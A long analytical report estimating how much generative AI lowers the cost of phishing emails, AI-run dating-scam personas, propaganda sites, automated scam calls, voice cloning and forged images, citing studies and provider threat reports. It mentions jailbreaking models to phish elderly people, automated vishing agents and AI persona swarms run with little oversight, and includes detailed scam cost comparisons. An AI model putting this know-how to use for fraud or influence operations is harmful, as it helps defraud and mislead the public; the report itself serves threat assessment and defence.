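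This comparison understates the experts' hourly earnings. They wrote one email about a research project and sent it to their whole group of about 25 people, but the calculation counts 30 minutes for every recipient. If the 30 minutes is spread over 25 recipients, each email takes 1.2 minutes and the experts earn about $81 an hour. By that measure, AI gave hardly any advantage in the experiment. Heiding and colleagues doubt that a shared email would work on a larger and more varied group, and automated research should save the most with such groups. They also estimate that building the tool took $16,120 worth of labour. At the same wage and payoff rate, a phisher would need to target about 10,000 people to recover that amount.

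Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked on a link. The experiment shows that such emails can work, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI made them more effective. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious.

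The text of a phishing email now costs so little to generate that its price hardly matters. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing (2026)* puts the cost at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email. Heiding and colleagues earlier estimated that the fresh web domains a phisher needs to stay ahead of spam filters add about one cent per email. If that estimate still holds, the domains cost at least two and a half times as much as the text.

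### A dating network that still hired people

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a China-based studio that divided its work between models and people. The studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 personas running on Claude exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person.

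Users had a quota of matches and messages, and bought more with in-app coins. Because the studio earned money from the conversation itself, it could profit from someone who talked for two weeks and never sent money to a supposed lover. It therefore had less need to filter out people who would only chat.

The studio bought its access through resellers, and Anthropic does not report how much the studio paid. For a rough estimate, suppose that for each message the model read 3,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 100 new tokens, then wrote 50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's official rates, all 2.36 million messages would cost about $9,400, or 38 cents per user. With GPT-6 Luna, the total would be about $130.

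A person who wrote two messages a minute would need almost 20,000 hours to send as many, which is equivalent to 117 people working 12 hours a day, every day for two weeks. At $5 an hour they would cost about $98,000. If a compound spent only $10 a day on keeping each captive worker, the bill would be about $16,400. On these assumptions a frontier model saves less than half the cost of forced labour, which makes the insiders' earlier claim about API prices plausible. The cheap model saves more than 99 percent, but this estimate doesn't show whether it could hold users' interest for two weeks.

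The studio still paid real people to appear in the same feed, roughly one for every three AI personas. They made live video calls and followed users back on social media to reassure doubtful users that the app was genuine. They also sent messages, often by tapping one of three replies suggested by a smaller model. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow.

This arrangement suggests that people had become most valuable for proving that a real person was there. Squire's guarded buyer wanted similar proof, and an invented phone number was enough only because the buyer couldn't call it. One video call may be enough to end a user's doubts, and a model can then send the next hundred messages. The studio's need for human labour therefore grows with the number of suspicious users and much less with the amount of conversation.

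Those people may still have been a large expense. At $15 an hour, a five-minute call costs $1.25, more than three times the estimate for all of a user's messages at frontier prices. The studio also had to disguise the links between its apps and hide features from app-store reviewers, which takes skilled work. Without figures for wages, revenue or victims' losses, outsiders can't calculate the studio's uplift per dollar.

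Gressel and colleagues' interviewees consistently said that senior staff at the compounds take over when it is time to extract the money, since a mistake at that point can waste weeks of preparation. In Fortune (2025), the researcher Ling Li says language models may eventually automate the later steps too. Li co-wrote the romance-baiting study, so this is not an independent forecast.

There is little sign yet that AI is reducing the number of people held in scam compounds. PBS quotes Amy Pope, head of the International Organization for Migration, as seeing "so many more" cases of people trafficked into scam work. The increase fits Koorimannil's experience, because software that lets one captive worker approach 50,000 people a month makes that worker more valuable to the compound. It may also reflect better detection of trafficking.

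The Myanmar division's staffing gives a rough ceiling on what full automation could save there. If the 87 percent of staff who do the talking also accounted for 87 percent of the cost, automating their conversations for free would raise uplift per dollar to 7.7. If forced labour is so cheap that they account for only 40 percent of the cost, the ceiling is 1.7. The lower figure is probably closer for a compound, but a scammer who pays ordinary wages for long conversations could come much nearer to 7.7. Both figures assume that the scams bring in the same amount of money, so a more persuasive model would raise them.

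## Does cheap text make influence operations more effective per dollar?

Influence operations are covert, organised attempts to change what a public believes or does. They have long relied on paid writers. Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 600 employees in 2014. If a language model can write the posts, an operation should get cheaper. It is harder to establish whether it also gets more effective, because influence operations have no countable result like the payments scammers receive from victims.

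Musser has modelled the first half of this question. The model uses five quantities to compare a short post written by a person with one that a language model drafts and a person checks.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Musser used |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41–$9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes per hour | 5–25 |
| α | How many times faster a person checks a draft than writes a post | 2–10 |
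| p | Share of drafts good enough to use | 0–1 |
| IC | Computing cost per draft (inference cost) | $0.0006–$0.024 |

The wages and writing speeds come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. The range for α comes from studies of programmers who used AI, so it is the least reliable input.

A post written by a person costs w/L. With AI, the same person gets through αL drafts an hour, so checking costs w/(αL) per draft, and computing adds IC. Only a share p of the drafts are usable, so each usable post takes 1/p drafts on average. AI is therefore cheaper when

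(w/(αL) + IC)/p < w/L.

At the middle of each range, a worker who earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour produces them at 36 cents each. The same worker can check 90 AI-generated drafts an hour, which costs about 6 cents per draft, and computing adds about one cent. If three drafts in four are usable, a finished post costs 9.4 cents.

The computing cost, IC, is so small relative to wages that dropping it barely changes the condition. Dividing both sides by w/L then gives 1/(αp) < 1, or α > 1/p. Someone who checks drafts six times as fast as they write them saves money as long as more than one draft in six is usable. The wage cancels out, so the same rule applies to a badly paid troll and a well-paid consultant, although the consultant's employer saves more dollars.

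Musser ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of values. The average human-written post cost 44 cents, the figure quoted earlier. This is higher than in the example above because slow writers pull the average up. AI broke even when p, the share of usable drafts, was about 0.25, with a 95 percent range of 0.12 to 0.51. Nearly all of that uncertainty came from α. With 75 percent of drafts usable, costs fell by about 67 percent, close to the 70 percent maximum, which would save $3 million over ten million posts.

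### The same sum at late-2026 prices

At the prices given earlier, the computing for a short post costs about 0.36 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and almost nothing with GPT-6 Luna. Models have probably also become more reliable since 2023. By Musser's count, GPT-3, a 2020 model, stuck to the assigned claim in 16 of the 18 propaganda articles it wrote for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The table assumes that 95 percent of a current model's drafts are usable and keeps the wage and working speeds from the example.

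| Method | Cost per usable post | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Person writes | 36 cents | – |
| 2023 model, 75% usable, person checks | 9.4 cents | 74% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 95% usable, person checks | 6.8 cents | 81% |
| GPT-6 Luna, 95% usable, person checks | 6.4 cents | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, nobody checks | 0.4 cents | 99% |

Three years of cheaper and better models cut the cost of a checked post by only about three cents, because almost all of the remaining cost is paying for the checking. An operator who wants to save more has to stop checking. Musser thought that could work for campaigns that aim only to distract, where the quality of a single post hardly matters. One operator in rural Bangladesh has since come close to running without checks. According to Anthropic, this person used one script to have Claude write fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image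 prompts, and a second to queue the finished videos on YouTube well in advance.

The effect on a whole operation depends on how much of its budget goes to writers. Musser cites a press estimate that the Internet Research Agency budgeted $10 million in 2014, half of it for cash payments, probably wages. Suppose all of that half went to people writing posts. An 81 percent saving on it would cut total cost by about 41 percent and raise uplift per dollar to 1.7, if the posts did as much harm as before. Free text would raise it to 2. The true figures must be lower, since some of those employees did other work.

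Some operations had little money to save on writing. Musser estimates from the size of Twitter's published data that accounts linked to Serbia had together posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021, as had accounts linked to Saudi Arabia. But many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran, which cost almost nothing to produce. A language model would not make such posts cheaper, though it would make them more varied and harder to spot.

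### Fake accounts are cheap too

If text was not the main obstacle, fake accounts are the next likely one. Platforms usually make a new user enter a code sent to a phone number, and a grey market sells access to numbers that can receive one. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification in the year to July 2025 cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The global average was about $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

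Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called these costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post. The actual costs are somewhat higher because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. A buyer who had to pay for failures would spend nearly five times the first provider's list price on each working account. Even then, a thousand accounts on the cheaper platforms would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

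Elections seem to push up some prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, where users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered anywhere can post about any election. A 15 percent rise on a one-dollar account would not deter a funded operation, but it suggests that propagandists buy accounts in this market.

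Fake views and comments are also for sale. A 2022 study found that about ten euros bought some 90,000 views or 200 comments on a typical post. Each comment therefore cost about five cents, including the account and the posting. Musser's average cost for a human-written post is nearly nine times as high, so the sellers can hardly have been paying people that rate to write each comment.

So an operator could buy text and accounts cheaply before language models could write well. But at these prices, the operator could not buy an account that real people follow and trust, or one that survives for months without a ban.

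### What AI did for one propaganda site

The best field evidence comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site tied to Russia. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories from other outlets almost word for word. It then began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. The researchers learned this from bits of the prompts left in published articles.

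Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had slowed just before the switch to AI, and a comparison with the slow period would have overstated AI's effect. Subjects also became more varied, with the average article's score on a measure of topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Coverage of guns and crime grew even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles no less persuasive than the earlier ones and the site no less credible.

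The 2.4-fold increase can't be read as uplift per dollar, because outsiders don't know what the site spent and the researchers could not rule out other changes, such as new staff. Musser's comparison with a paid writer doesn't fit this site, because copying an article is already almost free. The main gain was probably flexibility. With AI, the operators could take a story from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media, add the slant they wanted and publish text that no search would match to its source. They also had the model score articles for importance, apparently to choose which ones to use.

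Wack and colleagues think most of these articles, too, served mainly to make the site look genuine, so that it could pass off more than a dozen carefully invented stories as news. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelenskyy of Ukraine buying yachts. Publishing 2.4 times as many rewritten articles may have helped the site a little, but it is unlikely to have done 2.4 times as much damage. AI may have helped more with the similar fake local newspapers that appeared within months of the BBC exposing the site in December 2023.

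Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, two of the same researchers, have now measured how far such stories spread. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Warren and Linvill describe tracking 11 false stories from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign, about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used alongside Zelenskyy's name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could measure each story's share of posts about him on X. In the week after a story appeared, it made up about 8 percent of those posts on average.

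This is a large effect, and it weakens the common view that covert propaganda never reaches anyone. But the researchers chose well-documented stories, which probably did better than most, and a keyword count includes people who mocked them. The campaign also spread its stories through influencers who already had followers. A language model makes it cheap to invent more stories like the one about Zelenskyy's wife going shopping, but it does not give a campaign access to those influencers.

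### Thousands of articles, few readers

Investigators often grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in a Brookings paper of the same name. It measures how far content spreads across platforms and communities, because outsiders can observe that much more easily than whether people changed their minds. The grades in the examples below are Anthropic's own, from its September 2026 report.

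| Category | How far the content gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 posts in praise of Kenya's energy minister |
| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | The two commercial networks described below |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Bangladeshi fake-news videos |
| Four | Mainstream media | Pro-Russian content on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
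| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | – |
| Six | A policy response, or a call for violence | – |

The first of the commercial networks, which Anthropic calls GTG-54002, is close to a pure test of cheap text. Anthropic traced it to a French advertising agency that apparently worked for paying clients of different political leanings. The agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different readers. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments.

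If each article required the model to read 2,000 tokens and write 1,000, all 8,913 would cost about $500 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. Paying a person Musser's middle wage for an hour's work on each would cost about $49,000. The model would cut the cost of writing by 99 percent, but most of the articles drew little visible engagement.

The test seems fair, even though Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience. The sites were publishing in a coordinated way by 11 September 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December onwards, so they had nearly three months to find readers, and possibly much longer.

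The second network, GTG-84005, was a platform that a Turkish technology company sold for manipulating elections in Malaysia. It managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, and its operators loaded it with census data and millions of voter records covering all 222 constituencies. Claude was more useful for programming than for writing. It built the dashboards and the software that made new accounts behave normally for a while before the operation used them. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, which would have cost a little over $110 at the 2022 market rate.

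Content reached more people when the operator already had a broadcaster. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator (GTG-04001) used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group founded in 2017. Four other accounts (GTG-24015) used Claude to produce copy for Russian state outlets, including Sputnik and RT. Some of that copy aired, although one Telegram post that Anthropic could match to it had only about 2,000 views. Claude let one employee do the work of several, but the outlets already had their audiences. The uplift for such an outlet comes from saving on wages, so it is limited by the share of the budget spent on writing.

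Influence operations can also reach an audience without state-owned media. Maitland and Lee (2025), in *400 and Counting*, found that covert Russian operations had overtaken official state media as a source of false claims about the war in Ukraine, though the study counted claims rather than readers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance repeated one of the campaign's false stories, which seems to qualify for Category Five.

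The scale also misses some kinds of harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works better for operations that try to go viral than for others. In one of Anthropic's Category Two cases, people linked to an Iranian opposition group had an AI agent study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then impersonate him to his contacts inside Iran. The audience was tiny, but people in Iran who talk politics with an impostor may be taking a serious risk.

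Influence operations can also target software. The French agency wrote its articles partly to raise its sites in search rankings, and such text can also reach chatbots that search the web. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate in the weeks before the November 2026 midterms. If publishing large amounts of text reliably changed chatbots' answers, volume would be worth much more than it appears from human engagement figures, but one episode is not enough to show that it does.

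### Would swarms of AI personas change the economics?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI to go beyond the cheaper writing discussed so far and coordinate influence operations itself. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a goal, adapt to people's reactions in real time, work across platforms and need little human oversight. A swarm could join many communities, learn how each one talks and make a fringe opinion look like common sense by voicing it through accounts that seem unconnected.

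Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this at least partly to the limits of human labour, since paid staff could not test thousands of variations or maintain thousands of convincing characters for years, though many people take it as evidence that such propaganda doesn't work. If they are right, Musser's model leaves out the most important change, because it holds the value of each post fixed. An AI swarm would save money on targeting, conversation and account upkeep as well as writing, and might gain the trust that cheap accounts lack.

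Parts of this already exist. The dating studio described earlier ran thousands of AI personas, and the Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 X accounts that used AI to hold automated conversations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. It also quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, describing a speed and scale "that we've never seen before". But the leaked documents don't show what GoLaxy achieved.

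Google's evidence suggests otherwise. Mitchell reports that in September 2026 Google said it had not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign, though it had seen operators become more productive at translation, writing and inventing personas. The cloned activist complicates this a little because it held live political conversations. But nobody has shown that it changed anyone's mind, and it relied on a real person's reputation.

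Later assessments have not overturned Google's. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risk in Africa, describes the full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched". Neither of the two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) was a swarm in this sense. They relied on invented journalists and a think tank to appear credible, a much older tactic.

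The dating studio is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Its users had downloaded and paid for an app in order to talk to strangers. A political swarm has to start conversations with people who did not ask for one, on platforms that try to remove it. X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts. At ten cents each, new verifications for all of them would cost about $20,000, a tiny sum for a government. But if a swarm's advantage is that its characters spend years earning trust, its owner would also lose those years of work in a ban.

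## What do cloned voices and automated calls save?

A phone scammer needs a voice the victim will trust and someone to do the talking. Generative AI can supply either one alone, and the savings differ.

Voice-cloning software takes a recording of someone and speaks any text in a close imitation of that person's voice, so a caller can pose as a particular son, manager or president. This makes the imitation cheaper to produce, but somebody still has to choose the target, find a recording of the right person and collect the money. Cloning matters mainly because it may raise the share of calls that succeed.

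Automation replaces the caller's labour. Speech recognition turns the victim's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis speaks it over the phone. This repeats until someone hangs up. Automation makes the conversation stage cheaper whether or not the voice is cloned.

*Small models, big threats* models two versions of the same fraud. In the simpler version, attackers only leave the cloned-voice voicemails described earlier. In the fully automated version, a language model also answers the victim's friends and family in real time.

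### What a borrowed identity is worth

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the recording, told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes to make and cost $1, and that Kramer paid $150 for it. Kramer said the whole stunt cost about $500.

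The $1 was only 0.2 percent of the $500 Kramer spent. Robocalls are much older than generative AI, and a human impressionist could have recorded the message once for a dialling system to play to everyone. If an impressionist had charged $500 instead of Carpenter's $150, the operation would have cost $850, so the clone's uplift per dollar would be 1.7. The harm is harder to measure. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, and there is no good evidence that the call kept many people at home. The Federal Communications Commission later fined Kramer $6 million.

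Before voice cloning, a scammer had almost no way to buy a convincing imitation of a stranger's daughter, since even an impressionist couldn't provide one. Without a clone, the scammer has to say "Grandma, it's me" and hope that panic and a bad line keep the victim from noticing the wrong voice. The value of cloning to the scammer therefore depends on how many more people pay when the voice is right.

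Nobody has measured well how much cloned voices and automated calls save. *It Really Worked!*, a study of seven pairs of relatives or friends, used calls in a cloned familiar voice that appeared to come from a trusted number. The calls were persuasive, but the study changed the voice and the number together, so it can't show how much the voice contributed, and 14 people are too few to estimate a conversion rate.

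In a much larger experiment, reported in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a call and asked how they would respond. When a cloned voice played a sister in distress, 36 percent said they would or might comply, compared with 16.5 percent across all five scam stories. But participants had to imagine that the voice was their own sister's, and about 33 percent said they would or might comply when a human voice asked for a donation. The result is better evidence of which stories work than of how much it helps to copy a voice the victim knows.

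### The price of an automated call

The first experiments on automated calls date from 2024, and their results are now dated. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether software could carry out the tasks in a phone scam. They connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could hold live voice conversations, to a web browser and had it attempt five scams five times each. A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the experiment did not test persuasion.

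| Scam | Successes in five calls | Cost of a successful call |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | $0.19 |
| Moving cryptocurrency | 2 | $0.12 |
| Obtaining a gift card as a fake tax official | 1 | $0.17 |
| Moving money from a bank account | 1 | $2.51 |

Fang and colleagues report an average cost of under 75 cents per successful scam, which excludes the 16 calls that failed. If a failed call cost as much as a successful one of the same kind, the average would be $1.82, and a successful bank transfer would cost $12.55. The bank transfer was expensive because the agent had to read long web pages, not because it talked for longer. Many of the other failures came from misheard usernames and passwords. Both problems should have shrunk as models have become better at using websites and understanding speech.

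Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. ("Vishing" is phishing by phone.) They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and take three calls each. One call in three was an attempt to get information a secretary should keep private: the chief executive's direct number, a password or a social security number. Software made every call in a stock voice, so the experiment involved no cloning.

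Of the 60 participants who received no warning, 46 gave the information away. Of the 60 who heard that phone fraudsters had already tricked the company, 20 still did. The malicious calls lasted 109 seconds on average and cost 38.5 cents:

- Speech synthesis: 27.7 cents
- Language model: 6.5 cents
- Phone line: 3.2 cents
- Speech recognition: 1.1 cents

Dividing the cost by the success rates gives 50 cents per success against people given no warning and $1.16 against people given the strongest warning. A cheap current model would cut the language-model cost to about a tenth of a cent, but this would reduce the total by only a sixth because speech synthesis was the main cost.

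The success rates overstate how well the calls would work on real targets, because the participants were expecting them, were playing someone whose job is to be helpful, and had only made-up secrets to protect. A scammer who obtained a chief executive's phone number would also still have to turn it into money. Keepnet Labs, which sells training against phone scams, cites Verizon data in which a median of about 2 percent of people fell for simulated phone-based attacks, compared with about 1.4 percent for email.

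The experiment had no human callers for comparison either, because Figueiredo and colleagues considered it impractical to have staff make hundreds of calls. Automation removes the need for that labor.

### A call centre against software

In their voice study, Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the six voice models they tested would earn roughly $1 to $3 an hour. Building the system would cost about $16,120 in labour, so even the most profitable model would take 226 days of continuous calling to recover that cost.

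That figure assumes the software makes one call at a time. With 50 lines it would take less than five days, provided there were enough people to call and phone companies didn't block the numbers. The comparison also overstates the cost of human callers, because few scam centres pay American wages. In an online reply about cheaper labour, Heiding pointed to the team's email study as evidence that AI is also cheaper than scammers in lower-income countries, but that result depends heavily on how the human experts' writing time is counted.

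For a comparison with a lower wage, suppose that a caller costs $5 an hour, since reliable figures for scam centres are lacking. Assume also that a conversation takes two minutes, close to the average in the secretary experiment, and that the caller loses another half minute per conversation to calls that don't reach a person. *FEND* (2026) sampled 1,000 outbound calls from a commercial AI calling service and found that only 48 percent reached a human. Another 45 percent went to voicemail or an answering machine, and 7 percent reached another AI, such as a phone's call-screening assistant.

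The caller therefore has 24 conversations an hour. The phone line costs about three cents per conversation whether the caller or the software makes the call, and the software's unanswered calls cost nothing. The last row of the table assumes that speech synthesis has become five times cheaper since 2024 and that the language model is practically free.

| Caller | Cost per conversation | Cost per success if 2% comply | Cost per success if 1% comply |
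|---|---|---|---|
| Person at $15 an hour | 66 cents | $33 | $66 |
| Person at $5 an hour | 24 cents | $12 | $24 |
| Software at 2024 prices | 38.5 cents | $19 | $39 |
| Software at 10 cents a call | 10 cents | $5 | $10 |

If software and human callers each persuade 2 percent of the people they call, software at 2024 prices is more cost-effective than the $15 caller but not the $5 one. At 10 cents a call, it is more cost-effective than both, and its uplift per dollar over the $5 caller is 2.4.

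If automation halves the conversion rate to 1 percent while people stay at 2 percent, the 10-cent software costs $10 per success, compared with $12 for the $5 caller, and uplift per dollar falls to 1.2. Software at 2024 prices now costs more per success than even the $15 caller. For the 10-cent software to beat the $5 caller, its conversion rate must be at least 42 percent of the caller's.

Cost per success is also the wrong thing to minimise when targets are scarce. If a scammer has a list of 1,000 people and gains $200 from each victim, the $5 callers find 20 victims and make $3,760 after costs, while the software finds 10 and makes $1,900. A scammer who has bought a list of wealthy pensioners would therefore earn more by paying people to call them, even though software does more harm per dollar. Someone who impersonates a bank that half the country uses can dial more numbers, and will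 prefer the software.

Combining software and human callers may cost less per success than using either alone. If software opens every call and passes one person in ten to a $5-an-hour human caller for five minutes, the average conversation costs about 14 cents. If that is enough to keep the conversion rate at 2 percent, each success costs about $7.

Cloning a relative's voice requires research on each target. Suppose a worker paid $5 an hour takes 20 minutes to identify a relative and find a recording. That adds $1.67 to a 24-cent conversation, so to be worthwhile the cloned call has to succeed about eight times as often as an ordinary one, or bring in more from each victim. If software could do the research for the four cents that Heiding and colleagues spent on each AI email, the cloned call would need to succeed only about 1.2 times as often. Cloning is therefore worth most to scammers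 who have already automated this research.

### Criminals still keep people on the line

Investigators have mostly found phone scams that combine automation with human operators. In the scam call centres that Group-IB studied in 2025, synthetic voices delivered recorded messages or made the first contact, and AI responders answered incoming calls before transferring victims to a human. People still handled the critical stages, and full automation was not widespread.

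A year later, Eric Huber, who leads TD Bank's work on disrupting fraudsters, gave a similar account at the Black Hat security conference. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) reports that he demonstrated Editone, a tool with built-in voice cloning that drafts replies suited to a particular victim. Huber stressed that such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it. Workers in scam compounds were among the users.

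ATHR, a criminal product described in Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026), comes closer to full automation. It sends an email with a fake security alert and a phone number. When the recipient calls, an AI agent works through a ten-part script about suspicious activity on the account and asks for a six-digit verification code. The system can also route calls to people. One operator can run campaigns impersonating several companies at once.

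Having the victim make the call avoids the voicemail problem. Only people who believed the alert will phone, so the criminal pays only for conversations with them. The Nigerian email Herley describes selects targets in much the same way.

ATHR costs $4,000 plus 10 percent of profits. The upfront fee is about a quarter of what Heiding and colleagues estimate it costs to build a voice system from scratch, but the commission may matter more. On a $200 theft, the commission is nearly $20, about four times the $5 that the software costs per success at 10 cents per attempt and a 2 percent conversion rate. A further fall in speech prices would hardly change what an ATHR customer pays.

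The screenshots from Abnormal AI, which sells email security, include a dashboard with 243 interactions and 12 active sessions. They are evidence that the product works as software, but they don't show how many victims paid or how often the AI agent succeeded without human help.

### How much AI voice fraud is there?

Surveys are an unreliable measure of how common AI voice scams are. *Small models, big threats* cites a 2023 survey finding that about a quarter of American adults had experienced one or knew someone who had. One victim with 20 friends can produce 21 positive answers to that question, and few people who receive a strange call can tell whether a machine made it.

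Surveys of companies have a similar weakness. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41 percent of chief information security officers (CISOs) had seen deepfake voice attempts on employee phone calls in the past year. By comparison, 79 percent had seen email phishing or similar attacks. Keepnet Labs gives the sample as 297. The headline's "hit" is too strong, since an attempt need not succeed. The survey also counts a company with 50,000 employees and one suspicious call the same as a company that gets one every day. And the security officer usually has to rely on an employee's impression that the voice was fake.

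Official warnings provide even less information about frequency. Three weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, the FBI warned that scammers use AI to imitate candidates' voices in order to collect fake donations and personal data, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*. The warning is good evidence that scammers use this method, but it includes no count of victims.

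In 2025, 22,364 complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. That was about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses reported across all complaints. Cloned-voice distress scams, in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble, accounted for only a little over $5 million, as iTnews reports in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Business email fraud linked to AI accounted for more than $30 million, some of which may have involved an executive's cloned voice. The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low.

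Even if the true figure for distress scams were ten times higher, it would be small compared with losses from ordinary impersonation. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reported 2025 losses of $2.1 billion to fake technical and customer support and $798 million to impersonation of government officials. Scammers often run these frauds from call centres, and they need to sound like a plausible official, not like someone the victim knows. Voice cloning therefore adds little to these calls, though automation could make all of them cheaper.

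## What do synthetic images and video save?

A fake image or video can be a means to a crime or the harm itself. A fraudster who forges a passport or imitates a chief executive on video still has to get the money. Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate has already done much of the harm, and sharing it takes only a few more seconds.

In most frauds, pictures are a small share of the cost, so cheaper ones save little. When the picture is almost the whole offence, the offender can put nearly all of the saving into reaching more victims. Sextortion lies in between, because the blackmailer can make the picture cheaply but must still frighten someone into paying.

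### Documents, receipts, profiles and advertisements

Old prices are scarce, so the table compares each use of AI with the nearest older method. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) is the source for the price of a generated identity document. It describes a service called OnlyFake that sold them from $15. The prices of made-to-order deepfake videos and live tools come from Group-IB. The receipt row assumes ten minutes of editing at $15 an hour for the older method, and one minute of typing instructions plus a three-cent picture for AI.

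| Use | Older method | With AI | Picture's share of total cost | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | $70–$100 | From $15 | High if the fraud uses up many identities | Getting past other checks |
| Receipt | $2.50 of editing | 28 cents | Almost all | Submitting the claim |
| Profile photo | A stolen photo, free | 3 cents | Almost none | Running the scam behind the profile |
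| Celebrity advertisement | A photo with an invented quote, nearly free | $5–$50 a clip | About 1% in the example below | Buying advertising, taking the money |
| Face swap in an identity check | Paying someone to open an account | Free software, or $1,000–$10,000 for a live tool | Unknown | Obtaining real identity cards |
| Impersonation on a video call | No close equivalent | $5–$50 for a recorded clip, or a live tool | Under 1% in the examples below | Research, performance, laundering |

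Gressel and colleagues found that scammers paid $70 to $100 for documents to set up profiles, and those documents may have been better than OnlyFake's. If a $15 forgery works as well, the saving matters a great deal in a small fraud. For each payment received, the marketplace seller in the earlier example spent $7 on identity and half a cent on conversation. A $15 document would cut the identity cost to $1.50 per payment and, if there were no other costs, raise uplift per dollar to 4.7.

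Faking receipts comes closest to a fraud whose only cost is the image, because an employee who pads an expense claim already has access to a claims system and a bank account to receive the money. On the assumptions above, AI makes each receipt nine times cheaper. But an employee can submit only so many claims before somebody notices, so the total gain stays small.

Profile photos are almost the opposite case. Scammers could always copy a stranger's photos for free, so generating a face saves them no money. But anyone who searches the web for a generated picture will find no original, which can keep the profile running longer. A longer-lived profile spreads the cost of its account over more victims, and that may be worth far more than the three cents.

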